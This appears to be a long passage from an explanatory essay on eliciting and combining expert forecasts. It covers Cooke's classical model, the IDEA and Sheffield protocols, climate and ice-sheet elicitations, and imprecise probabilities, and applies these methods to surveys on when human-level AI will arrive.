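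He generally prefers to show each expert's curve separately. If experts have very different theories, a combined curve may represent nobody's opinion. The CCSP report recommends working out the consequences of each school of thought separately, so that decision-makers can see whether the disagreement affects their choice. When the experts' curves overlap a lot, the method of combining them makes little difference.

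Morgan advises most firmly against combining experts' distributions when they are inputs to a non-linear model. Suppose two experts estimate how far research has to go before HLMI and how fast it is moving. One says 10 units at 1 unit a year, and the other says 40 units at 4 units a year. Both expect HLMI in 10 years. If an analyst pools the distances and the speeds separately, half of the combinations pair one expert's distance with the other's speed. These give 2.5 years and 40 years, which neither expert believes.

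### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke combines experts' judgements, but he tests the experts first. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, the experts usually give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

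These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Over N test questions, the analyst counts the shares s of true values that fall in each interval. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Roughly speaking, C is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that calibrating experts means adjusting their answers.

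An expert could do well on this score by giving enormous ranges, so the method also uses an information score,

I = the average over all test questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the full range that falls in the expert's interval i. The full range covers every expert's values and the true value, plus a margin of 10%. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale. Narrower answers produce a higher score.

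An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least a cutoff α, and zero otherwise. The analyst usually chooses the α that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. The final forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

For example, suppose Dana and Omar answer ten test questions, each with a full range from 0 to 100. Dana always gives 20, 50 and 80, and Omar always gives 40, 50 and 60. Of the ten true values, one is below 20, two are between 20 and 40, two between 40 and 50, two between 50 and 60, two between 60 and 80, and one above 80.

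| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score, I | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.19 | 0.002 |

Omar's information score is five times Dana's, but her calibration score is about 460 times his, so she gets 99% of the weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, she would get all of it. In the 33 studies of real panels that Colson and Cooke examined, the most accurate expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the least accurate expert's. Their *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

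Volcanologists used the method as one of the main procedures for supporting decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date from 1995 to 2018. They could watch the volcano, make forecasts for the months ahead and see which came true. Experts can't check forecasts of HLMI's arrival this way, because it will arrive at most once.

### The Sheffield method and IDEA

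Other methods rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield method, statisticians ask a group of experts to agree on one probability distribution. The blog Healthcare Economist describes two rounds, in which experts first make private judgements and then review them as a group. A facilitator asks what an impartial, rational observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which experts can agree on without giving up their own opinions.

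In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and discuss the differences, which allows them to correct misreadings and share evidence. They also consider why the opposite of what they expect might happen. Each expert then gives a second private estimate. The analyst combines these second estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

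The CCSP report warns that groups can converge because people dislike conflict or because one or two members dominate. It suggests that experts discuss the evidence together but make their judgements alone, which is closer to IDEA than to the Sheffield method. The difference could be large for HLMI. If half of a Sheffield panel expected it in the 2030s and half in the 2080s, an impartial observer might reasonably hold a very wide probability distribution, but a reader who saw only that distribution would not know the panel had split.

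### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Weighting experts by their performance on the test questions scored better than weighting them equally in all but one study. But this comparison used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge them, which favors performance weights. In a fairer test, the analyst chooses the weights using some of the questions and judges them on the rest.

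Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested performance weights in 2008 by removing one question at a time. They did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it was no longer significant when they extended the test to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50% for each side. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert, who now gets four times the weight of the second. This lowers the combined probability of tails to 32%, and the analyst then tests that forecast against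 the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, with each removed in turn, the combined forecast's likelihood score is about a hundredth of the score with equal weights.

Later tests divided the questions into larger groups. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score (C × I) than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 0.001.

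On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panel's advantage came from narrower ranges. Its information score was about twice the equally weighted panel's, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of accuracy small, because calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands. Someone who worries mainly about being surprised by an extreme result might disagree. Cooke also invented the method, and the test uses the method's own score. But in a larger analysis of 62 studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of held-out predictions, a measure that does not depend on Cooke's score.

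The results also vary between studies. In one study, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. According to the CCSP report, some decision scientists remain unconvinced that weighting is a good idea. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", partly because it needs a set of good test questions.

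There is more agreement that experts should give ranges instead of single best guesses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts are often so extreme that the average may never converge, however many experts contribute. In ESPAI, four answers of "never" made the mean wait for HLMI useless.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists about it for a 1995 study. *CCSP's Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of the report that Morgan led, describes apparent broad agreement among all but one of them. They disagreed much more about how warming would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, which the chapter notes scientists had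 discussed less widely. Some of the agreement on climate sensitivity may therefore have come from knowing the usual figure, which would make their answers less independent than they looked.

In 2010, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues published interviews with 14 climate scientists in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*. They gave the experts three scenarios for how strongly greenhouse gases and other factors would warm the planet. All 14 named the effect of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about temperature. But careful interviews did not bring them to agree on the amount of warming. Even for a moderate scenario, their median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 °C to 1.8 °C, and the middle halves of some experts' probability distributions did not overlap.

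The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, had put the upper end of its "likely" range for climate sensitivity at 4.5 °C. Zickfeld and colleagues took this to mean a 17% chance of a higher value, and 10 of the 14 experts gave a higher probability. Experts can therefore express more doubt in private interviews than a consensus document does. Earlier, 13 of 24 experts on airborne particles had also given a range that extended below the IPCC's.

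By 2020, researchers who combined several lines of evidence had estimated a 66% probability that a closely related measure of sensitivity was between 2.6 °C and 3.9 °C, and they judged values above 4.5 °C relatively unlikely. The ten experts had less evidence in 2010, so this doesn't mean they were wrong then. Most of the 14 also expected the next 20 years of research to reduce their own uncertainty only modestly, which now looks too pessimistic for the field as a whole.

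### Ice sheets

Two studies used Cooke's method to combine experts' estimates of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, instead of leaving the experts' curves separate. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published the first in 2013. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published the second, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, in 2019.

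| Study | Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall | 3.5 °C | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues | 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues | 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Climate researchers Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected in 2015 to the 2013 result, arguing that the experts had disagreed strongly and that the pooled curve hid this. Using the same answers and a method less sensitive to outliers, they estimated the 95th percentile at 53 cm instead of 84 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that combining experts' percentiles in this way tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Their evidence, which Colson and Cooke repeat, was that averages of the experts' percentiles failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the same 33 studies. In the forecasts of US growth and inflation, however, averaging percentiles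 had done better than averaging probabilities.

For the 2019 study, 22 experts attended two-day workshops in the United States or Britain. The researchers specified the warming so that disagreement about climate sensitivity would not affect the answers about ice. They also asked how the processes were linked, for example how likely extreme surface melting was on an ice sheet whose flow into the sea was also extreme. Including these links raised the estimates by about 15%. An AI survey could similarly specify how much computing power researchers will have, and ask how likely HLMI is to arrive without FAOL.

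The experts had become less certain since 2013, although ice-sheet models had improved. Some of the new research had suggested additional ways for ice to collapse quickly. The IPCC's 2013 report had given a median of 19 cm and a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for a high-emissions scenario. After adjusting for differences in warming, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the likely range at 94 cm. Aspinall said in a University of Bristol announcement that looking only at the IPCC's likely range could lead to a poor evaluation of the risks. The IPCC's next report, in 2021, used the 2019 results only in its low-confidence projections.

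### What carries over to AI dates

Interviews would probably help most with definitions. In the trial interviews for ESPAI, some people seemed to misread the question about occupations. An interviewer who noticed this could explain the question again and find out how much of the 69-year gap remained.

It is less clear that interviews can produce a good forecast. Morgan's first warning is that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He is most doubtful when outcomes depend on how people and societies behave. The arrival of HLMI depends partly on physical limits and the properties of algorithms, but also on investment, regulation and discoveries nobody has made yet. By Morgan's standard, AI researchers might know a lot about AI and still be unable to predict when HLMI will arrive.

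Cooke's method would at least let an analyst check the experts' shorter-term forecasts, since many LEAP questions resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute hopes to identify the panelists who do best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

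Performance weighting relies on test questions that resemble the target question, but they may not be similar enough to HLMI. Even in Cooke's own studies, researchers rarely learn the true values of the quantities they set out to estimate, so the held-out tests mostly check whether performance on one set of test questions predicts performance on another. Using AI benchmarks as test questions adds another problem, because the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose Omar expects slow progress and forecasts scores on ten benchmarks. If one new training method raises all ten scores, he could miss every one, and the formula would count ten mistakes although he made only one. An expert who expected fast progress might get a high score for one lucky guess.

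Definitions can also change before a question resolves. The programming benchmark regularly gets new problems, so 33% on one set may not mean the same as 33% on the next. This is harder to handle for AGI, because people who see the same system may disagree about whether it qualifies.

AI experts also have personal stakes in their forecasts. Some work for companies whose value depends on investors expecting rapid progress, and others have built careers on warning about AI or on doubting it. The CCSP report found that climate experts nearly always tried to give their honest best judgement, partly because their colleagues might ask them to defend it. But it also said that funding, politics and earlier public statements could influence them. Asking experts for reasons and counterarguments doesn't remove their financial interests.

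### Whether discussion narrowed disagreement about AI

LEAP is closer to ESPAI than to Morgan's interviews, although its panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Experts and superforecasters usually give similar numbers, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, their explanations reveal deep disagreements. Some attribute data center construction and the high valuations of AI companies to a financial bubble. Others expect AI agents to bring in much more revenue without requiring companies to hire more staff. Two people may therefore give the same number for incompatible reasons, and Morgan advises against combining forecasts in that situation.

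The institute's earlier persuasion tournament was more like IDEA. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks of several kinds of global catastrophe. They forecast alone at first, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their answers. The organizers offered prizes for good forecasts and for persuasive explanations. By the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues report that few participants changed their minds. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks, so neither had a good record on the nearer-term questions.

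*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a smaller project in 2023 in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so a typical panel might have converged more. Both groups already thought that powerful AI was likely by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen after it arrived. No one seems to have run a comparable exercise with people who disagree about when HLMI will arrive.

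## The view that experts' beliefs are imprecise and should be reported that way

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answers gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years in one format and 50% in the other. If Ruth gave both answers, an analyst could average them to 40%, or an interviewer could ask her to choose. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that she has an exact probability to find. Her evidence may rule out 5% and 95% without favoring any number between 30% and 50%. If a survey requires a single figure, she has to pick one, and her pick depends on the wording. On this view, she should report the range instead.

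### Why there may be no exact number

*Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of estimating the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why the probability isn't 0.7497.

The arbitrariness can be much larger than that. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler about quantities that people can measure in two ways. Suppose Ruth believes only that HLMI is between 10 and 100 years away. If she spreads her probability evenly over the waiting time, the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 10/90, or 11%. But she could instead spread it evenly over the speed of research. A wait of 10 to 100 years means that research covers between 1% and 10% of the remaining distance each year, and HLMI arrives within 20 years if the speed is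 at least 5%, so the chance is now 5/9, or 56%. Her evidence gives her no reason to prefer either calculation.

An exact probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses should give heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give the same answer because neither side seems more likely. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a man who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, or even what a neutral answer would be. Forecasting HLMI is arguably more like predicting that next object than predicting the toss of a familiar coin.

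Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if they think red is more likely than blue, and the second if they think the opposite, so no exact probabilities fit both. A person whose probability for blue is a range from 0 to 2/3 can consistently prefer the bets with known odds. Some later experiments found this pattern less often, and two economists have suggested that people avoid the unknown odds because they suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage.

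Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the amount of evidence people have affects how much they revise their probabilities when they learn more. One more toss barely changes the first person's probability for heads but may change the second person's a lot. This distinguishes the two people but doesn't explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

### A vague event or an imprecise belief

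A forecast can also be inexact because the event is vaguely defined. Suppose Ruth gives AGI a 60% chance within 20 years if it means software that can do most office work, and a 20% chance if it also has to include robots. If an interviewer asks her about "AGI" without defining it, she might answer "20% to 60%". She has an exact probability for each meaning, so the interviewer can remove the range by specifying which meaning to use.

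Experts can have imprecise beliefs even about precisely defined events. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked scientists about large changes that warming might set off. They defined the loss of the Amazon rainforest, for instance, as the conversion of at least half its area to seasonal forest, savannah or grassland, and told experts to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of it. Yet a third of the experts' probability ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1.

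The philosopher Isaac Levi draws another distinction, between people who have an exact belief but can't report it and people who have no exact belief. A good interviewer might help the first group find their number, but would be helping the second group invent one.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce represent a person's belief by a set of probability distributions. Joyce compares the set to a committee. Each member has a complete and coherent forecast that is compatible with the person's evidence, and the members disagree. One member of Ruth's committee might expect current methods to be enough and give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Another might think it needs a new discovery and give it 30%. For an event A, the lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any member p gives:

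lower P(A) = min p(A), upper P(A) = max p(A).

It follows that the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of "not A".

Walley interprets these bounds as the most Ruth will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives within 20 years (30 cents) and the least she will sell one for (50 cents). For a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI does not arrive by then, she will pay up to 50 cents and charge at least 70. With separate buying and selling prices, her two survey answers no longer expose her to a certain loss.

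This is different from being unsure which exact probability is right. If Ruth thought 30% and 50% were equally likely to be the correct figure, her expected winnings would be the same as if she believed 40%, so she should be willing to buy or sell at 40 cents. Kriegler and colleagues make this point to explain why they asked for ranges rather than probabilities of probabilities.

An interviewer could test whether Ruth's belief is imprecise. Suppose she can't choose between $100 if HLMI arrives within 20 years and a lottery with a 40% chance of winning $100. If 40% is her exact probability, raising the lottery prize to $101 should make her choose the lottery. If her range is 30% to 50%, the extra dollar makes no difference, and she may remain undecided until the lottery is better or worse than the HLMI bet at every probability in that range.

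The two bounds leave out some of what Ruth believes. Suppose her range is 30% to 50% for HLMI and 30% to 60% for FAOL. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show whether she thinks FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI, though every member of her committee might agree that it is. An analyst who wants to check her coherence would have to ask her about the two events together.

Walley argues that a range can be an incomplete description of what someone believes. Ruth is definitely willing to pay 30 cents, and she might pay a little more if she thought about it longer. This is his answer to the objection that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two, since Ruth may be no more certain of 30% as her lower bound than she was of 40% as her probability.

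### Refusing a certain profit

Elga tells the jellyfish story as an opponent of imprecise probabilities, and his main argument is about bets offered one after another. In Ruth's case, someone first offers to sell her an HLMI ticket for 35 cents. Her range allows her to refuse, since she is only sure to buy at 30 cents or less. The same person then offers to buy an identical ticket from her for 45 cents, and she may refuse again because she is only sure to sell at 50 cents or more. If she had accepted both offers, the tickets would have canceled out and she would have made 10 cents whatever happened.

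A person with an exact probability never turns down both offers. She wants the first if her probability is above 35% and the second if it is below 45%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that at least one decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets, and according to the encyclopedia they also find that the stricter rule gives odd advice in other cases. Ruth's mistake, if it is one, is also milder than the one in the original betting argument, because she misses a profit of 10 cents but never locks in a loss. Elga's argument is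 also about how to act on a belief, whereas Ruth only has to describe hers in a survey.

### Learning that widens a range

New evidence can make an exact probability imprecise, an effect philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example begins with a claim that Ruth knows nothing about, so her probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over a fair coin so that she can't tell which side is heads. He writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He then tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

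Before the toss, Ruth's probability for heads was exactly one half. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her probability for heads must therefore match her probability for the claim, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up, so she knew in advance that looking at the coin would leave her with no idea how it had landed. White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities, since seeing the claim or its denial face up seems to give her no evidence about whether the coin landed heads.

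Defenders answer that the result is informative for anyone with a view about the claim. If ten people had exact but different probabilities for it, they would all begin at one half for heads and end up disagreeing, without any of them having made a mistake. Ruth's committee does the same. This is a fair reply, but with imprecise probabilities, the statistician I. J. Good's famous result, roughly that free information has positive expected value, no longer holds without qualification. The example also shows that a narrow range doesn't always mean a lot of evidence, since Ruth's probability for heads was exact before she had seen anything.

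### Ranges that never narrow

A very wide range can make learning impossible. Suppose an AI system succeeds at something four times as likely if HLMI will arrive within 20 years as if it won't. Each committee member multiplies their odds by four. The table shows what happens to three starting ranges after one such success and after five independent ones:

| Starting range | After one success | After five successes |
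|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 63% to 80% | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 4% to 99.7% | 91% to 99.999% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Someone who starts with the full range never learns anything, because the range includes odds of zero for HLMI, which are still zero after multiplying by four. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is quite a general problem for people who adopt every probability compatible with their evidence.

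Walley accepts the result for complete ignorance, but he thinks complete ignorance is rarely a useful starting point and recommends a slightly narrower range. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Another suggestion is to dismiss committee members who had considered the new evidence extremely unlikely. Each solution requires deciding which extreme views to leave out, and the evidence alone may not settle that. An AI survey could ask anyone who answers "0% to 100%" what evidence would change their mind.

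### How Kriegler and colleagues elicited ranges

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists completed a computer questionnaire about climate tipping points. Nine declined to give any probabilities. The published results cover five events: reorganization of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, loss of the Amazon rainforest and a more persistent El Niño. For each event they chose, experts estimated the chance that warming would trigger it by 2200 under three temperature scenarios.

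The questionnaire elicited each range in steps. It first asked whether the event was more likely to happen than not. It then listed verbal descriptions of probability, such as "unlikely", and asked which ones the expert would reject. The expert then gave a lower and an upper bound. These steps were meant to exclude probabilities that conflicted with the expert's beliefs rather than to find the best one. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

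Kriegler and colleagues had a practical reason to accept probability ranges. People who read about a dramatic event may give it some probability just because it is on the questionnaire. With a range, an expert can express concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. Experts gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of answers for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

Asking for ranges makes it harder to reward honest answers. The Brier score gives people a reason to report an exact probability truthfully, but most studies of ranges simply ask people to state them. An expert worried about looking foolish can widen her range.

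### Combining several people's ranges

Suppose three AI researchers give these probability ranges for HLMI within 20 years: Nadia says 5% to 20%, Paul says 30% to 50%, and Tess says 45% to 90%. The union of their ranges contains every probability that at least one of them allows, and the convex hull also fills in any gaps. The intersection contains only the probabilities that all three allow. An analyst can also average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, using fixed or variable weights.

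| Rule | Combined range |
|---|---|
| Union | 5% to 20%, and 30% to 90% |
| Convex hull | 5% to 90% |
| Average, each weight between zero and double an equal share | 13% to 77% |
| Average, each weight within half of an equal share | 20% to 65% |
| Average, equal weights | 27% to 53% |
| Intersection | Empty |

The convex hull can only widen as more people answer. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle 70% of respondents gave probabilities from 4% to 75% for HLMI within 20 years, so the hull of the whole sample would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

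The intersection has the opposite problem. It is empty here because Nadia's highest probability is below Paul's lowest. If Nadia had not taken part, it would have been 45% to 50%, which looks like a precise forecast even though Paul and Tess largely disagree. Taking the intersection makes sense if every range is certain to include the right answer, but then it could not be empty.

Averaging the bounds avoids both extremes, but it can hide disagreement completely. If the three researchers had given exact probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, the average would have been exactly 50%, with no range. The equal-weight average therefore describes how imprecise the typical researcher's beliefs are, and a reader would also need the individual ranges to know how far apart the researchers are.

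Even including the forecasts that lie between those of two experts can add a belief that neither holds. Suppose both experts think a breakthrough in algorithms and a large increase in chip production are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives each event a probability of 1/2 and both together a probability of 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the events are correlated in the averaged forecast. The convex hull of the two forecasts includes this average, so unlike their union, it doesn't preserve the experts' agreement that the events are independent.

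### A lower bound for at least one tipping point

Kriegler and colleagues averaged the bounds, which they found was less sensitive to outliers than the other rules they tried. For each event, they used only the experts who had rated their own knowledge of it most highly. They had no good way to measure which experts were more reliable, so they calculated results both with equal weights and with weights that could vary from zero to double an equal share.

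They also wanted the probability that warming would trigger at least one of the five events. This depends on how the events are linked. For example, if one event has a 30% chance and another has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one is 58% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 40% to 70% if nobody knows how they are related. Kriegler and colleagues therefore asked experts how much triggering one event would raise or lower the probability of another, again as a range. They then looked for the lowest overall probability that was compatible with all the answers:

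| Warming relative to 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were uninformative, as the lowest was 0.86. The lower bounds were still high enough to cast doubt on the usual view of tipping points as unlikely disasters. Even after allowing for the experts' doubts and for uncertainty about whom to trust, the chance of triggering one or more of the events with high warming was at least 56%. Participation was voluntary, so those who took part may have been more worried than other scientists. The answers about the Atlantic circulation roughly matched those from detailed interviews with 12 scientists, although five of the 12 had also taken part in this study.

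Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, used a different rule to combine imprecise judgements about tipping points and also found relatively large probabilities. This is less independent support than it may seem because, according to Lam and Majszak (2022), papers on the subject very often rely on the same few elicitations, including the one by Kriegler and colleagues.

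### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC expresses uncertainty on two scales. Its likelihood scale gives a probability range for each phrase on a fixed list. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, which depend on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its 2013 report, the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C, and medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6 °C.

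The two scales can distinguish forecasts that look identical. The IPCC had given the same range of 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C in 1990, when scientists had far less evidence. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risks, says in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* that the probabilities are easier to understand than the confidence levels but readers need both.

Readers often misunderstand probabilities expressed in words too. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors had in mind. For phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", people tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look those definitions up. A later study found the same tendency across 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought people's interpretations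 closer to the official definitions. An AI survey that reported its ranges only in words would therefore add another framing effect to those it already has.

### Linking confidence to the width of a range

In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill propose a way to connect the two scales. They start with the probability distributions that experts consider most plausible and add less plausible ones in stages. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so it produces wider ranges, and the experts can be more confident in those ranges. In one example, a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is 40% to 60%. She can be more confident in a range of 30% to 70%, and more confident still in 10% to 90%.

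Ruth could similarly have medium confidence that the chance of HLMI within 20 years is between 30% and 50%, and high confidence that it is between 15% and 70%. These statements don't conflict. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting ranges at more than one confidence level for the same question, because someone with more at stake may want to rely only on the high-confidence range. They had found no case of the IPCC doing this.

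*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, concludes that the IPCC couldn't apply it coherently. If the probabilities describe chances in nature, they don't fit climate sensitivity, where the different probability curves in the literature mostly reflect incomplete knowledge. If they describe the experts' own beliefs, the experts would need a full set of curves that each take all the evidence into account. For most climate quantities, no such set exists, and there is no accepted way to rank the curves by plausibility. Bradley and colleagues reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025) that they never required a particular procedure for producing the confidence judgements, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report did use a version of the procedure that the critic considers unworkable.

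The critic's second point is a bigger problem for AI. Climate scientists can compare estimates from temperature records, ancient climates and physical models, but HLMI forecasters have much less to compare. Ruth could still report a range she is fairly sure of and one she is very sure of, but it would be hard to establish that her "high confidence" meant the same as another researcher's.

### How much imprecision explains

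*Imprecise Probability I*, an online post, uses these ideas to offer a possible explanation for why the two question formats get different answers. If Ruth is asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance, she may give the earliest year in which any member of her committee reaches 50%. If she is asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, she may give only what every member would accept. Her first answer then reflects her upper probabilities, and her second reflects her lower ones. This explanation fits the median answers from 2023, in which the fixed-probabilities group implied higher chances than the fixed-years group at every horizon where the two can be compared.

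Imprecision alone wouldn't produce this pattern. If people picked numbers from their ranges at random, the two formats would give similar results on average, but the fixed-years format has given later dates in every survey that compared them. To explain this, we also have to assume that people answer questions about probabilities cautiously. We could test that assumption by asking Ruth for both the chance that HLMI will arrive within 20 years and the chance that it won't. If she reports lower probabilities, she should say 30% and 50%, for a total of 80%. The British intelligence analysts in Mandel's experiment erred in the other direction, giving four exclusive possibilities a total of more than 150%. But they were working from statistics about four tribes, and people may behave differently when asked about one distant event.

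A more direct test would ask two groups of AI researchers for ranges, one group in each format. If both groups gave about the same range, the format would mostly be affecting which number people choose from within it. If the fixed-years group's whole range implied later dates, the format would be changing the range itself, and reporting ranges wouldn't remove the framing effect.

The existing data can't distinguish experts with exact beliefs from experts with imprecise ones, because ESPAI asks each person for exact numbers in one format. The spread of answers across people doesn't show how imprecise any one person's beliefs are. Adamczewski reports that, after merging HLMI and FAOL, the middle half of the experts' curves give probabilities from 25% to 100% for 2103. That spread could come from researchers who each hold an exact but different view, or from researchers who all have roughly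 the same wide range.

For HLMI alone, a range that covers both formats is still informative. Someone who accepted the median answers as bounds would put the chance of HLMI at 30% to 50% within 20 years and 50% to 90% within 50 years. She could say that HLMI is a serious possibility within 20 years and more likely than not within 50 years.

The ranges must be much wider to cover FAOL as well. The median fixed-years answer for FAOL was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, so the combined ranges would be 2% to 50% and 10% to 90%. A lower bound of 10% might justify some precautions, just as the lower bounds for tipping points were useful without informative upper bounds. But a range of 10% to 90% is compatible with almost any view of when AI will be able to do all human work. Combining the ranges, like merging the dates for HLMI and FAOL, also requires assuming that tasks and occupations describe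 one event. If they don't, respondents may have a fairly narrow range for each, and merging the two would make their beliefs look more imprecise than they are.

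## The view that the numbers are too unstable to use

Averaging, correction, interviews and ranges all assume that Ruth has at least a vague belief about when HLMI will arrive. Skeptics doubt this. If asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the median by 69 years, a typical respondent may have had no date or range of dates in mind until the survey asked for one. She would then have put an answer together from whatever the question brought to mind. Another question would have brought other things to mind, and neither answer would be more faithful to her opinion, because she had no settled one.

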